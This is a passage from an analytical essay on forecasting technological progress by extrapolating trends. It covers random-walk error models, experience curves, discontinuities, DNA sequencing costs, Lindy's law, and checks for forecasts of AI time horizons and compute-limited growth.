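The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate year after year. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect the further the forecaster extends the line. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, uncertainty about the slope contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

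### A crossing date with probabilities

Suppose a technology has doubled in performance about once a year for five years, and the target is three more doublings away. K, the typical amount by which a year's progress differs from the average, is half a doubling. The forecaster estimates K from only five changes, so the errors follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does.

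| Years ahead | Expected position | Error (K × √(τ + τ²/m)) | Chance of being past the target | The same, with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 doublings short | 0.55 doublings | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 doubling short | 0.84 | 15% | 18% |
| 3 | At the target | 1.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 doubling past | 1.34 | 75% | 71% |
| 5 | 2 doublings past | 1.58 | 86% | 81% |
| 10 | 7 doublings past | 2.74 | 97% | 94% |

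The simple crossing formula gives three years. Under the model, the technology has an even chance of reaching the target by then, about a one-in-seven chance of being past it after two years, and about the same chance of still being short of it after five. The chance of reaching the target never quite gets to 100%, however long the wait, because five years of data can't rule out a true slope of zero.

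The last column allows for the fact that good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. In this version, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and the error variance becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ at 0, this reduces to the simpler formula. The table uses 0.63, the value that best matched the errors in Farmer and Lafond's tests. (The formula is only approximate for records as short as five years.)

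A K of half a doubling is also optimistic for a technology that improves this fast. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost, so faster trends were generally noisier. A technology whose cost halves every year would typically have a K of about 0.8 halvings. With that K and uncorrelated noise, the chance of being past the target is 25% after two years and 77% after five.

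When forecasters compare the future costs of two technologies, the variances of their forecast errors add up. Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels in 2013 with an imaginary rival that costs a third as much and whose cost has no trend. If solar's cost falls 10% a year, the two projected costs cross after 11 years. If the rival's cost never fluctuates, their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years and a 78% chance after twenty. If the rival's cost is as noisy as solar's, the chances are 18% and 71%. The extra noise makes both an early and a late crossing more likely without changing the central date.

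### How the forecasts did

For each year in each record, Farmer and Lafond used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then scored the resulting 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as uncorrelated noise would produce. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted errors match the observed ones. However, estimates from the individual records put θ at only about 0.25, so the higher value may be compensating for other faults in the model.

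For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to be slower or faster than the trend. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. Longer records also gave better forecasts, and errors kept shrinking as m increased from 4 to 16. This would be surprising if slopes changed so often that old data soon became useless.

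These results probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have applied this filter, because it requires data from later years. If a technology's costs fell for several years and then climbed back, it could fail the filter, and the bad forecasts made for it would be left out of the average.

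More than half of the technologies in the collection are chemicals, and many of the chemical records stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. All the records measure costs or prices, or something close to them, so they are better evidence about the cost of solar panels than about scores on an AI test.

### Does production predict costs better than the calendar?

Wright's law relates falling costs to cumulative production instead of time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on 51 technologies, comparing Wright's law with a constant yearly percentage fall in cost, which they call Moore's law. The Wright's law forecasts were only slightly better, even though they had the large advantage of using the industry's actual production for the years being forecast.

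Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it carries little more information than the date. A bad year for sales barely changes a total that has built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation for this smoothing:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(g/2)

Here g is the average growth rate of production. At 10% a year, tanh(g/2) is about 0.05, so cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as yearly production. Because it varies so little, both laws fit the past equally well, and their large errors occur in the same places.

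A forecaster who doesn't know future production would have to predict it too, which could easily cancel the small advantage. Wright's law is more useful for estimating how costs would change if a government paid for a million extra units, provided that production causes the savings, which cannot be determined from the test. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on technologies that improved a lot with hardly any production, and on others whose costs fell exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

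### Steps, waits and repeated crossings

A smooth line may describe progress poorly even when its average slope is right. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked the performance of the best product on sale each year for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers, computer memory and car batteries. Performance often stayed flat for a while and then rose in a step.

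Sood and colleagues' model, Step And Wait, separately forecasts how large a technology's next step will be and how long it will take to arrive. It combines the technology's own history with the histories of the others, and adjusts for factors such as the number of competing technologies. When they held back the last five years of each record, the model predicted them better than traditional methods such as S-curves. They also found that Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market.

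Suppose a technology doubles in one step every four years. A forecaster with three years of data will see no progress a quarter of the time, and a third of a doubling per year otherwise. The true average is a quarter of a doubling per year, so both forecasts are wrong, and in the first case the technology will seem to have reached its limit. In Sood and colleagues' data, technologies with long average waits between steps kept improving in large steps. Technologies that had already taken many steps tended to improve in smaller, more frequent ones.

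Some of this pattern comes from how progress is measured. The best product on sale can only stay the same or improve, and companies release products at intervals, so even steady progress in a laboratory would appear as steps. This makes little difference when forecasting products on sale, but it makes a flat stretch weaker evidence that the underlying research has stalled.

When technologies improve in steps, there may also be no single date when one overtakes another. Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that rivals' performance sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never crossed. In the traditional S-curve account, a new technology starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. But if two rivals are close and both improve in steps, the lead may only reflect which one took the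 latest step. An early lead is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting advantage than it seems, and older technologies can survive in niches long after they lose the lead.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, was rising by 2 a year and has now reached 800. That rise would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took only five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

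| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 (53%) |
| 100 years or more | 15 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 (32%) |

Only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge, produced all the jumps in the last row. In any given year, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend.

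The true frequency of jumps is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them and describes its count as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. Assuming that closer study would confirm a third of these, it estimates a rate of 4 in 50, or 8%, and suggests that even this may be too high.

Some jumps were more predictable than the past trend suggested. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as an ocean liner, but could fly only a short distance. Aeroplanes then got faster, but they didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one had the range to cross non-stop. It was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone tracking aircraft speed and range could have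 predicted this jump in the crossing record.

A jump can also come with a change in the rate of progress that follows. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The 1956 flight that raised the air speed record from 822 to 1,132 mph made 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts estimates that the record rose by 16 mph a year before that flight and 129 mph a year after it. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a run of discoveries in the late 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking.

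Other jumps were not followed by further growth. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that became infinite in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Someone who trusted the curve would have expected ships of unlimited size within a decade or so, much as Stine expected unlimited speed by 1982. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

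AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of the AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition. That is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly, because ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year jump means improving about a thousandfold at once. Even AlphaGo's sudden gain equaled only three or four years of progress at the long-run pace of Go programs.

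### DNA sequencing: a trend that broke twice

The fall in the cost of sequencing DNA sped up and then slowed down within a decade. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome at the centres it funds.

| Period | Cost at start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% |
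| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2011 to October 2014 | $7,700 to $5,700 | 10% |
| October 2014 to October 2015 | $5,700 to $1,250 | 78% |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 12% |

A forecaster who extended the previous five years' trend in the cost of sequencing a genome from October 2007 would have predicted $1.3 million for October 2011, about 165 times the actual cost. The same method applied in October 2011 would have predicted $24 for October 2015, about one-fiftieth of the actual cost.

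The random-walk model would not have prevented the first error. Fitted to the five years before October 2007, it gives a typical error of 0.54 in log cost for a forecast four years ahead. The actual error was 5.1, more than nine times as large. Under the model, an error of that size should occur in fewer than one in a thousand forecasts. The model does not represent trend breaks separately, so it can only count them as noise after they have occurred. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which include the break, DNA sequencing has both the steepest slope and the largest K of all 53 technologies.

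The first break occurred because the centres switched, around January 2008, from the traditional Sanger method to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. The first such machine had been on sale since 2005, so anyone following the technology had reason to expect costs to fall, but the institute's figures showed nothing unusual until its centres adopted the new machines. The break was therefore sudden partly because of when the centres changed their equipment, rather than how fast the technology was improving.

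AI Impacts' threshold of a ten-year jump would also have missed this break. Costs fell by 95% in the year to October 2008, about seven years' progress at the old pace. By October 2011 they were about 12 years ahead of the old trend, but no single year accounted for ten of those years.

### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

Forecasters who expect a trend to weaken, but don't know when, can use a damped trend. If each gain is 10% smaller than the last, the next ten periods add 5.9 times the latest gain instead of ten times. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie popularised the method in the 1980s, and it has since done well in Spyros Makridakis's competitions, in which forecasters predict data that the organisers have withheld.

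The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 used 100,000 time series. A standard method that extends the recent trend without damping had an average percentage error of 13.8%. Damping the trend reduced the error to 12.7%, or by about 8%. A flat forecast had an error of 13.1%, so on this measure extending the trend without damping was worse than ignoring it. For yearly data, damping reduced the error from 16.4% to 15.2%, or by about 7%.

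These gains are consistent but small, and they may not apply to technology. Most of the series came from business, finance, economics and demography, and the yearly forecasts extended only six years ahead. Few of those series grow by a steady percentage for decades. Tsai and colleagues note that technology forecasters have no generally accepted best method, partly because the best choice depends on the data and the user's needs.

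Solar power shows how damping can go wrong. The IEA rejected an exponential forecast in which annual additions grew by 27% a year. Damping that growth rate by a tenth each year gives about 330 GW for 2025, roughly half of what the world installed, while the undamped forecast was almost exactly right. In 2026, additions will probably be about 550 GW, compared with an undamped forecast of 834 GW and a damped one of about 360 GW. That would make the damped forecast closer in gigawatts, although both would be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. In both years, the damped forecast is much closer than the IEA's projection that additions would level off around 100 GW.

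Farmer and Lafond's tests are more relevant here than the competitions because they use technology data. They found no significant slowdown relative to the trend for the first 11 years, so damping the percentage change would have helped little on average over a decade in their sample, though it might have helped over longer periods.

### Lindy's law

A forecaster who does not understand what drives a trend can still use its age. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. Scott Alexander applies it to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. If the trend has lasted T years, then

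chance that it ends within t more years = t ÷ (T + t)

We are probably not at a special moment in a trend's life. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine, so we must already be more than seven-ninths of the way through it. If we are equally likely to be at any point in its life, the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. By the same reasoning, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago will probably erupt again within the hour, while one quiet for 100,000 years almost certainly won't.

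The essay counts AI's growth from 2019 and gives the 22% figure, though Alexander doubts whether the distribution behind it means much for AI. It also says the trend should last another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, since the formula gives a 50% chance that the trend ends by then. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a substantial chance that it will last an extremely long time.

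| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the essay's earliest date | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, the essay's main date | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| Mid-2024, when growth in time horizons sped up | 2.5 | 44% | Mid-2029 |

Moving the start from 2019 to mid-2024 doubles the chance of an early end, from 22% to 44%. Both dates are valid, but they define different trends. The first is AI's rapid improvement since 2019, and the second is METR's recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the second trend would have ended and the first would have continued.

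A trend can end by speeding up or by slowing down, and the formula gives the chance of either. Someone who quotes the 22% as the probability that AI will stall is assuming that any change will be a slowdown.

The formula gives fairly good odds that a trend will hold until a near target is reached. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in a little over seven months. If the current pace is counted from mid-2024, there is about a 20% chance that it will change before AI reaches that target.

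### Trends that people notice

Lindy's law assumes that the forecaster came across the trend at a random moment, but forecasters tend to notice a trend only once it has run long enough to look impressive. Suppose nobody notices a trend until it is five years old. Only the years after the fifth then count in the formula. For a seven-year-old trend, that is two years, so the chance of it ending within two more is 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 50%, instead of 2 ÷ (7 + 2) = 22%.

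A trend that has lasted for years can also look safer than it is. Imagine that 100 technologies start growing exponentially at the same time, and that each year a fifth of those still growing stop. After seven years about 21 are left, and people write papers about those 21. Each has a 36% chance of stopping within the next two years, the same as at the start. A long run is good evidence of durability only when we don't know how often trends stop. To learn how often they stop, we would need records of all the trends that stopped early, which people have little reason to keep.

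The essay's own examples have a similar problem. Besides solar power and the S-curve fitted to METR's data, it describes how United Nations demographers kept expecting birth rates to level off in countries where they went on falling. Alexander chose all three cases because forecasters had predicted the end of a trend too early. The cases show that this error is common enough to guard against, but not that it is more common than predicting the end too late.

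Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts give some reason to think that technology trends last longer than Lindy's law implies. Given a five-year record, the law puts the chance that the trend will change within five more years at 50%. Yet forecasts from five-year records were about as accurate as expected under a model with correlated noise and no trend breaks. Either many changes of slope were too small to matter, or the filter for improving technologies removed some of the worst changes, or both, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

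Alexander argues that anyone who says AI's progress will stop short of some alarming level should either offer a model of what will stop it or explain why Lindy's law does not apply. That demand is reasonable when the level is a year or two away on the present trend, but much weaker when it is further off. If AI needs ten more years at the present slope to reach a target, Lindy's law gives a trend with a seven-year record only a 7 ÷ 17, or 41%, chance of lasting that long. By Alexander's own rule, someone who predicts that AI will reach the target on schedule also needs a model.

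## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to check a forecast about AI

In this table, "too fast" means that the forecasters expected more progress than occurred, and "too slow" means that they expected less.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon speed | Women overtake men in 1998 | Men still 8.7% faster in 2026 | Too fast | A one-time gain from access to races had ended |
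| Speed of crewed vehicles | Near-infinite by 1982 | No new aircraft record since 1976 | Too fast | No faster kind of vehicle arrived |
| American supersonic airliners | 500 sold | None sold | Too fast | Sonic booms and fuel costs |
| Processor clock speed | 20 to 30 GHz in 2010 | 3.9 GHz | Too fast | Voltage stopped falling |
| Smallest feature in optical lithography | 1.44 microns | About 0.04 microns by the late 2000s | Too slow | Engineers improved every number behind the limit |
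| Solar capacity added per year | About 90 GW in 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 | Too slow | Costs fell and governments raised their targets |
| US nuclear capacity | At least 850 GW in 2000 | 98 GW | Too fast | Demand growth slowed and reactor costs rose |
| Chess, judged from the first programs | Computer champion by 1967 | 1997 | Too fast | Nobody had measured the slope |
| Chess ratings | Machines overtake the champion in 1997 | 1997 | About right | Computers kept getting faster |
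| Go ranks, at the long-run pace | 9 dan between 2015 and 2017 | 2016 | About right | A stall and a jump cancelled out |
| Driverless taxis | Large-scale launch in 2019 | Parts of 14 cities by 2026 | Too fast | Rare failures that demonstrations seldom showed |
| Reading medical scans | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at most | Level on some scans, and more radiologists than before | Too fast | Reading images is only part of the job |
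| Forecasting accuracy | Parity in November 2026 | Statistical tie by July 2026 | Slightly too slow | Specialised systems beat plain models |
| Time horizon, from the trend | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too slow | Too much weight on the long-run slope |
| Time horizon, from an S-curve | Ceiling of just over 3 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too slow | Curve fitting without a firm mechanism |

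Eight of these fifteen forecasts were too fast and five were too slow. Most of the cases are well known, so these numbers are not a base rate.

In most of the overestimates, the forecaster extended the trend in one quantity, but the error came from another quantity that it depended on. Intel's clock speeds depended on voltage, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor numbers on electricity demand, and the women's marathon times on how many women could train and race. Forecasters could have studied voltage, demand and participation separately. They underestimated lithography and solar power because they treated current practice or policy as fixed.

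The forecasts for chess, Go and the forecasting benchmark did well under conditions that seldom hold for jobs. People and machines were measured on the same scale, the human score barely moved, and the forecasters wanted to predict the score itself.

Forecasters can also overcorrect an earlier mistake, as Stine and Intel did. Cotra may have done so on a smaller scale. After METR tested Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that AI's time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. If it was 40 hours in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours by then, which is about twice the January forecast of 24 hours and half the revised one.

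These comparisons suggest seven questions to ask about any forecast that AI will overtake people at some kind of work.

### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal progress?

The forecasts for men's and women's running records contradicted each other because they used different scales. A quick way to check a forecast is to redraw the trend on another reasonable scale. If the crossing date moves by years, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale.

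Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's scale has an easy stretch between about two and 30 minutes. Cotra suspects there is another among very long tasks. A team can share a month-long project in a way that it can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. An AI that can do 80-hour tasks and divide bigger projects into pieces of that size might therefore jump to projects of many months without getting much better at any single piece.

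Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it works even partly, measured time horizons will rise sharply, and forecasters may mistake the jump for faster progress in general.

### What sustains the slope, and can it keep growing?

Transistor counts kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers. For AI, the most important input is computing power, or compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's trend if compute grew more slowly. They start from

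growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when either input improves by 1%. They then assume that better algorithms come mainly from running experiments, which also takes compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to compute, and so does the horizon:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

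If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Using those projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay was seven years, because AI would have made less of the necessary progress before the slowdown began. These dates assume METR's old seven-month doubling time, so they now look late, but the proportional rule applies to any starting pace.

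Whitfill and colleagues tested the rule by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in one family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this result decisive.

The slowdown is milder if algorithms keep improving at the same pace regardless of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. On that estimate, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by 27%. A doubling time of 3.6 months then becomes 4.9 months, compared with 7.2 months under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. The two results differ because they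 assume different degrees of dependence between better algorithms and more compute, and nobody has established how strong that dependence is.

### How far beyond the data does the forecast reach?

The semiconductor industry's roadmap for clock speed was accurate after three years and far too high after fifteen. A forecaster can test how much the length of a forecast matters by changing the inputs. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 forecast of when AI could do one-month tasks looked far enough ahead that the date depended much more on the rate of improvement than on the starting level. They calculated that a doubling time twice as long would delay the date by 4.8 years, while halving AI's time horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years.

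The same target, a working month of 167 hours, is now much closer, at about two doublings from a horizon of 40 hours. If each doubling takes twice as long as the assumed 3.6 months, the forecast date is seven months later, and if the starting horizon is only 20 hours, it is about four months later.

Published error ranges can make a long extrapolation look more reliable than it is. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. It refits the line to 10,000 random resamplings of the models and reports how much the date of reaching 2,000 hours varies. The paper notes that this range leaves out uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

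A short reach is no guarantee either. The marathon forecast looked only six years ahead, but its data were already out of date.

### Is the measure the job or a proxy?

A chess rating measures everything a chess program has to do, but disengagements were only a proxy for safe driving. Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people aim at them, which is known as Goodhart's law. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious risk for AI benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to a test, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data.

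The wording of the target can matter more than the shape of the curve. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave dates for two targets that sound almost the same. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

Naam's ratio of 33 between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal one is a rough estimate of how much a proxy can differ from the actual work in AI research. A forecast can avoid this problem by making narrower claims. *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, gives dates for the kind of task METR measures, but not for when companies will stop buying software from outside vendors.

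### What reliability does the job need?

A driverless car has to go millions of miles between serious failures, but a research agent can fail often and still save time if someone can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes the failures by hand, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, per task. That average falls to 0.8 hours at 90% success and to just over half an hour at 99%.

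When an agent's work isn't checked, the last few percentage points of reliability matter far more. If a project has 20 steps and every one must succeed, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the project 12% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% finishes it 82% of the time.

This helps explain why people value agents that fail so often. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that AI can change a job well before it reaches a 90% success rate on the job's tasks.

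### Does anyone predicting a slowdown name a mechanism and a date?

Frank Whittle correctly identified what would limit propeller aircraft. Lithography experts named a mechanism that would limit their technology and predicted when it would do so, but engineers got around it. A good forecast of a slowdown therefore also explains why nobody will get around the obstacle.

Some forecasts about AI are now specific enough to check against what happens. Whitfill and colleagues point to slower growth in compute from about 2028, and the essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* points to a fading boost from reinforcement learning in 2026 or 2027. Ge and colleagues also described a mechanism, but their dates came only from fitting the curve.

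### How did earlier forecasts from the same trend score?

The IEA's solar projections had been too low for over a decade, which was a good reason to distrust the next one. If nobody has kept a record of past forecasts, a forecaster can create one with a hindcast. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's trend only to models released before coding agents became widespread, then compares the fitted trend with later models. The paper adds that such a test cannot validate the future path.

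A close fit to past data is a poor substitute. Ge and colleagues' single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, measured in minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The S-curve failed within weeks. (The comparison also favoured it, since they had fitted it to minimise that error.)

Sarma and colleagues extended both of METR's slopes in early 2026. The long-run slope implied week-long tasks by the late 2020s, and the recent slope implied them as early as late 2026 or early 2027. The recent slope did better, but that is one success over less than a year, and the chip roadmap also did well at first. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few resolved forecasts by which to judge a method.

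### A worked example: from 23% to 46%

Someone might claim that OpenAI's agents will soon do nearly all of the company's shorter research tasks unaided, because their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. An AI classifier estimated both rates, and researchers changed which tasks they delegated to the agents between those months.

A straight line through the percentages gains 3.3 points a month and passes 100% after 16 months, which is impossible. Forecasters often avoid this by using log-odds:

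log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they have no upper limit. METR's formula gives another reason to use them, because an AI's log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length rise at a constant rate if its time horizon doubles at a steady pace. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this to convert METR's seven-month doubling time into success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours.

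Between March and October, the agents' log-odds rose from −1.21 to −0.16, an average of 0.15 a month. The table extends that rise in three ways.

| Assumption | April 2027 | October 2027 | Months to 90% | Months to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points every month | 66% | 85% | 13 | 16 |
| Same gain in log-odds every month | 68% | 84% | 16 | 32 |
| Gains in log-odds shrink by 5% each month | 64% | 76% | 34 | Never |

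In the last row, the success rate levels off just below 94%. If the gains had already been shrinking at that rate since March, the success rate would take almost six years to reach 90% and would level off below 91%.

Two measurements are not enough to tell which of these curves is right, because all of them fit both measurements, as would countless others. The next measurement might not help either, because the three forecasts for April 2027 are within four points of one another, and a change in what researchers delegate could easily move the success rate by that much.

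Small errors in the two measurements also change the forecast. If the March figure was three points too low and the October figure three points too high, the straight line in log-odds reaches 90% after 23 months. If the errors went the other way, it reaches 90% after 12 months.

On OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, a steeper rise in log-odds than on the shorter tasks. If both rates continued, agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones after 14 months. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the rates probably won't last.

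The claim also goes far beyond its data. In log-odds, the distance from the October figure to 90% is more than twice the distance between the March and October figures, and the distance to 99% is 4.5 times as large. On the forecasting benchmark, the remaining gap was only two-thirds of the distance models had already covered.

The claim does better on the question of proxies because these tasks are real work. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so even a 99% success rate would not measure the share of their job that the agents could do. Impossible requests might also keep the success rate below 90% permanently, and nobody has published how common they are. The data reasonably support a forecast of about 65% by April 2027 if the tasks stay similar and nothing interrupts the improvement, but they do not support any date for reaching 99%.

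### Objections to these checks

Anyone who wants to ignore a trend can find a check that it fails, because every scale has flaws and every forecast extends beyond its data. In 2018, the exponential forecast for solar power would have done badly on these checks because it looked twelve years ahead and depended on Chinese policy, yet it was almost exactly right for 2025.

The best protection is to apply the same checks to the rival forecast. The IEA's projection that solar additions would level off had the worse record of the two. Failing a check is a reason to widen the range of possible dates, usually in both directions. A critic who thinks a failed check justifies "never" or "not for decades" should give a date or a probability that others can score.

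People can also prepare for AI without waiting for a forecast to pass these checks. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers in advance. If AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research, they suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress. Neither trigger seems far off. The best models can do about a week's work, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, though it did so under supervision, which falls short of automation.

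The other objection is that AI helps to improve itself, unlike past technologies. It now writes much of the code for AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that this feedback could in principle make growth faster than exponential. If it does, a base rate from aircraft and solar panels could be badly misleading.

Computer chips are a partial counterexample, since engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of processors. Clock speed stalled anyway, because better design tools could not stop transistors from leaking current. Forecasts of runaway growth also have a poor record. *PREDICTION*, an online post from about 1996, finds many of the ideas behind a technological "singularity" in Stine's 1961 essay. It quotes another of Stine's extrapolations, that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

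Still, some evidence now supports the objection. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons reached that range in 2026, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably mostly because of AI. METR also warns that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

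The possibility of feedback particularly weakens some forecasts of a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress and that extra research labour does not speed it up. Their date of 2033 would no longer hold if AI researchers could find better algorithms without more compute. *From AGI to ASI* points out that nobody knows when obstacles to such feedback would set in.

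How much this uncertainty matters depends on the target. Suppose AI's time horizon is 40 hours and its last doubling took 3.6 months:

| Time for each doubling | Months to reach a working month | Months to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the one before | 5 | 10 |
| Always 3.6 months | 7 | 20 |
| 20% more than the one before | 10 | 39 |

Feedback of this strength brings the date forward by only about two months for tasks that take a working month, but it halves the wait for tasks that take a working year. A slowdown of the same strength nearly doubles the wait for the year-long tasks.
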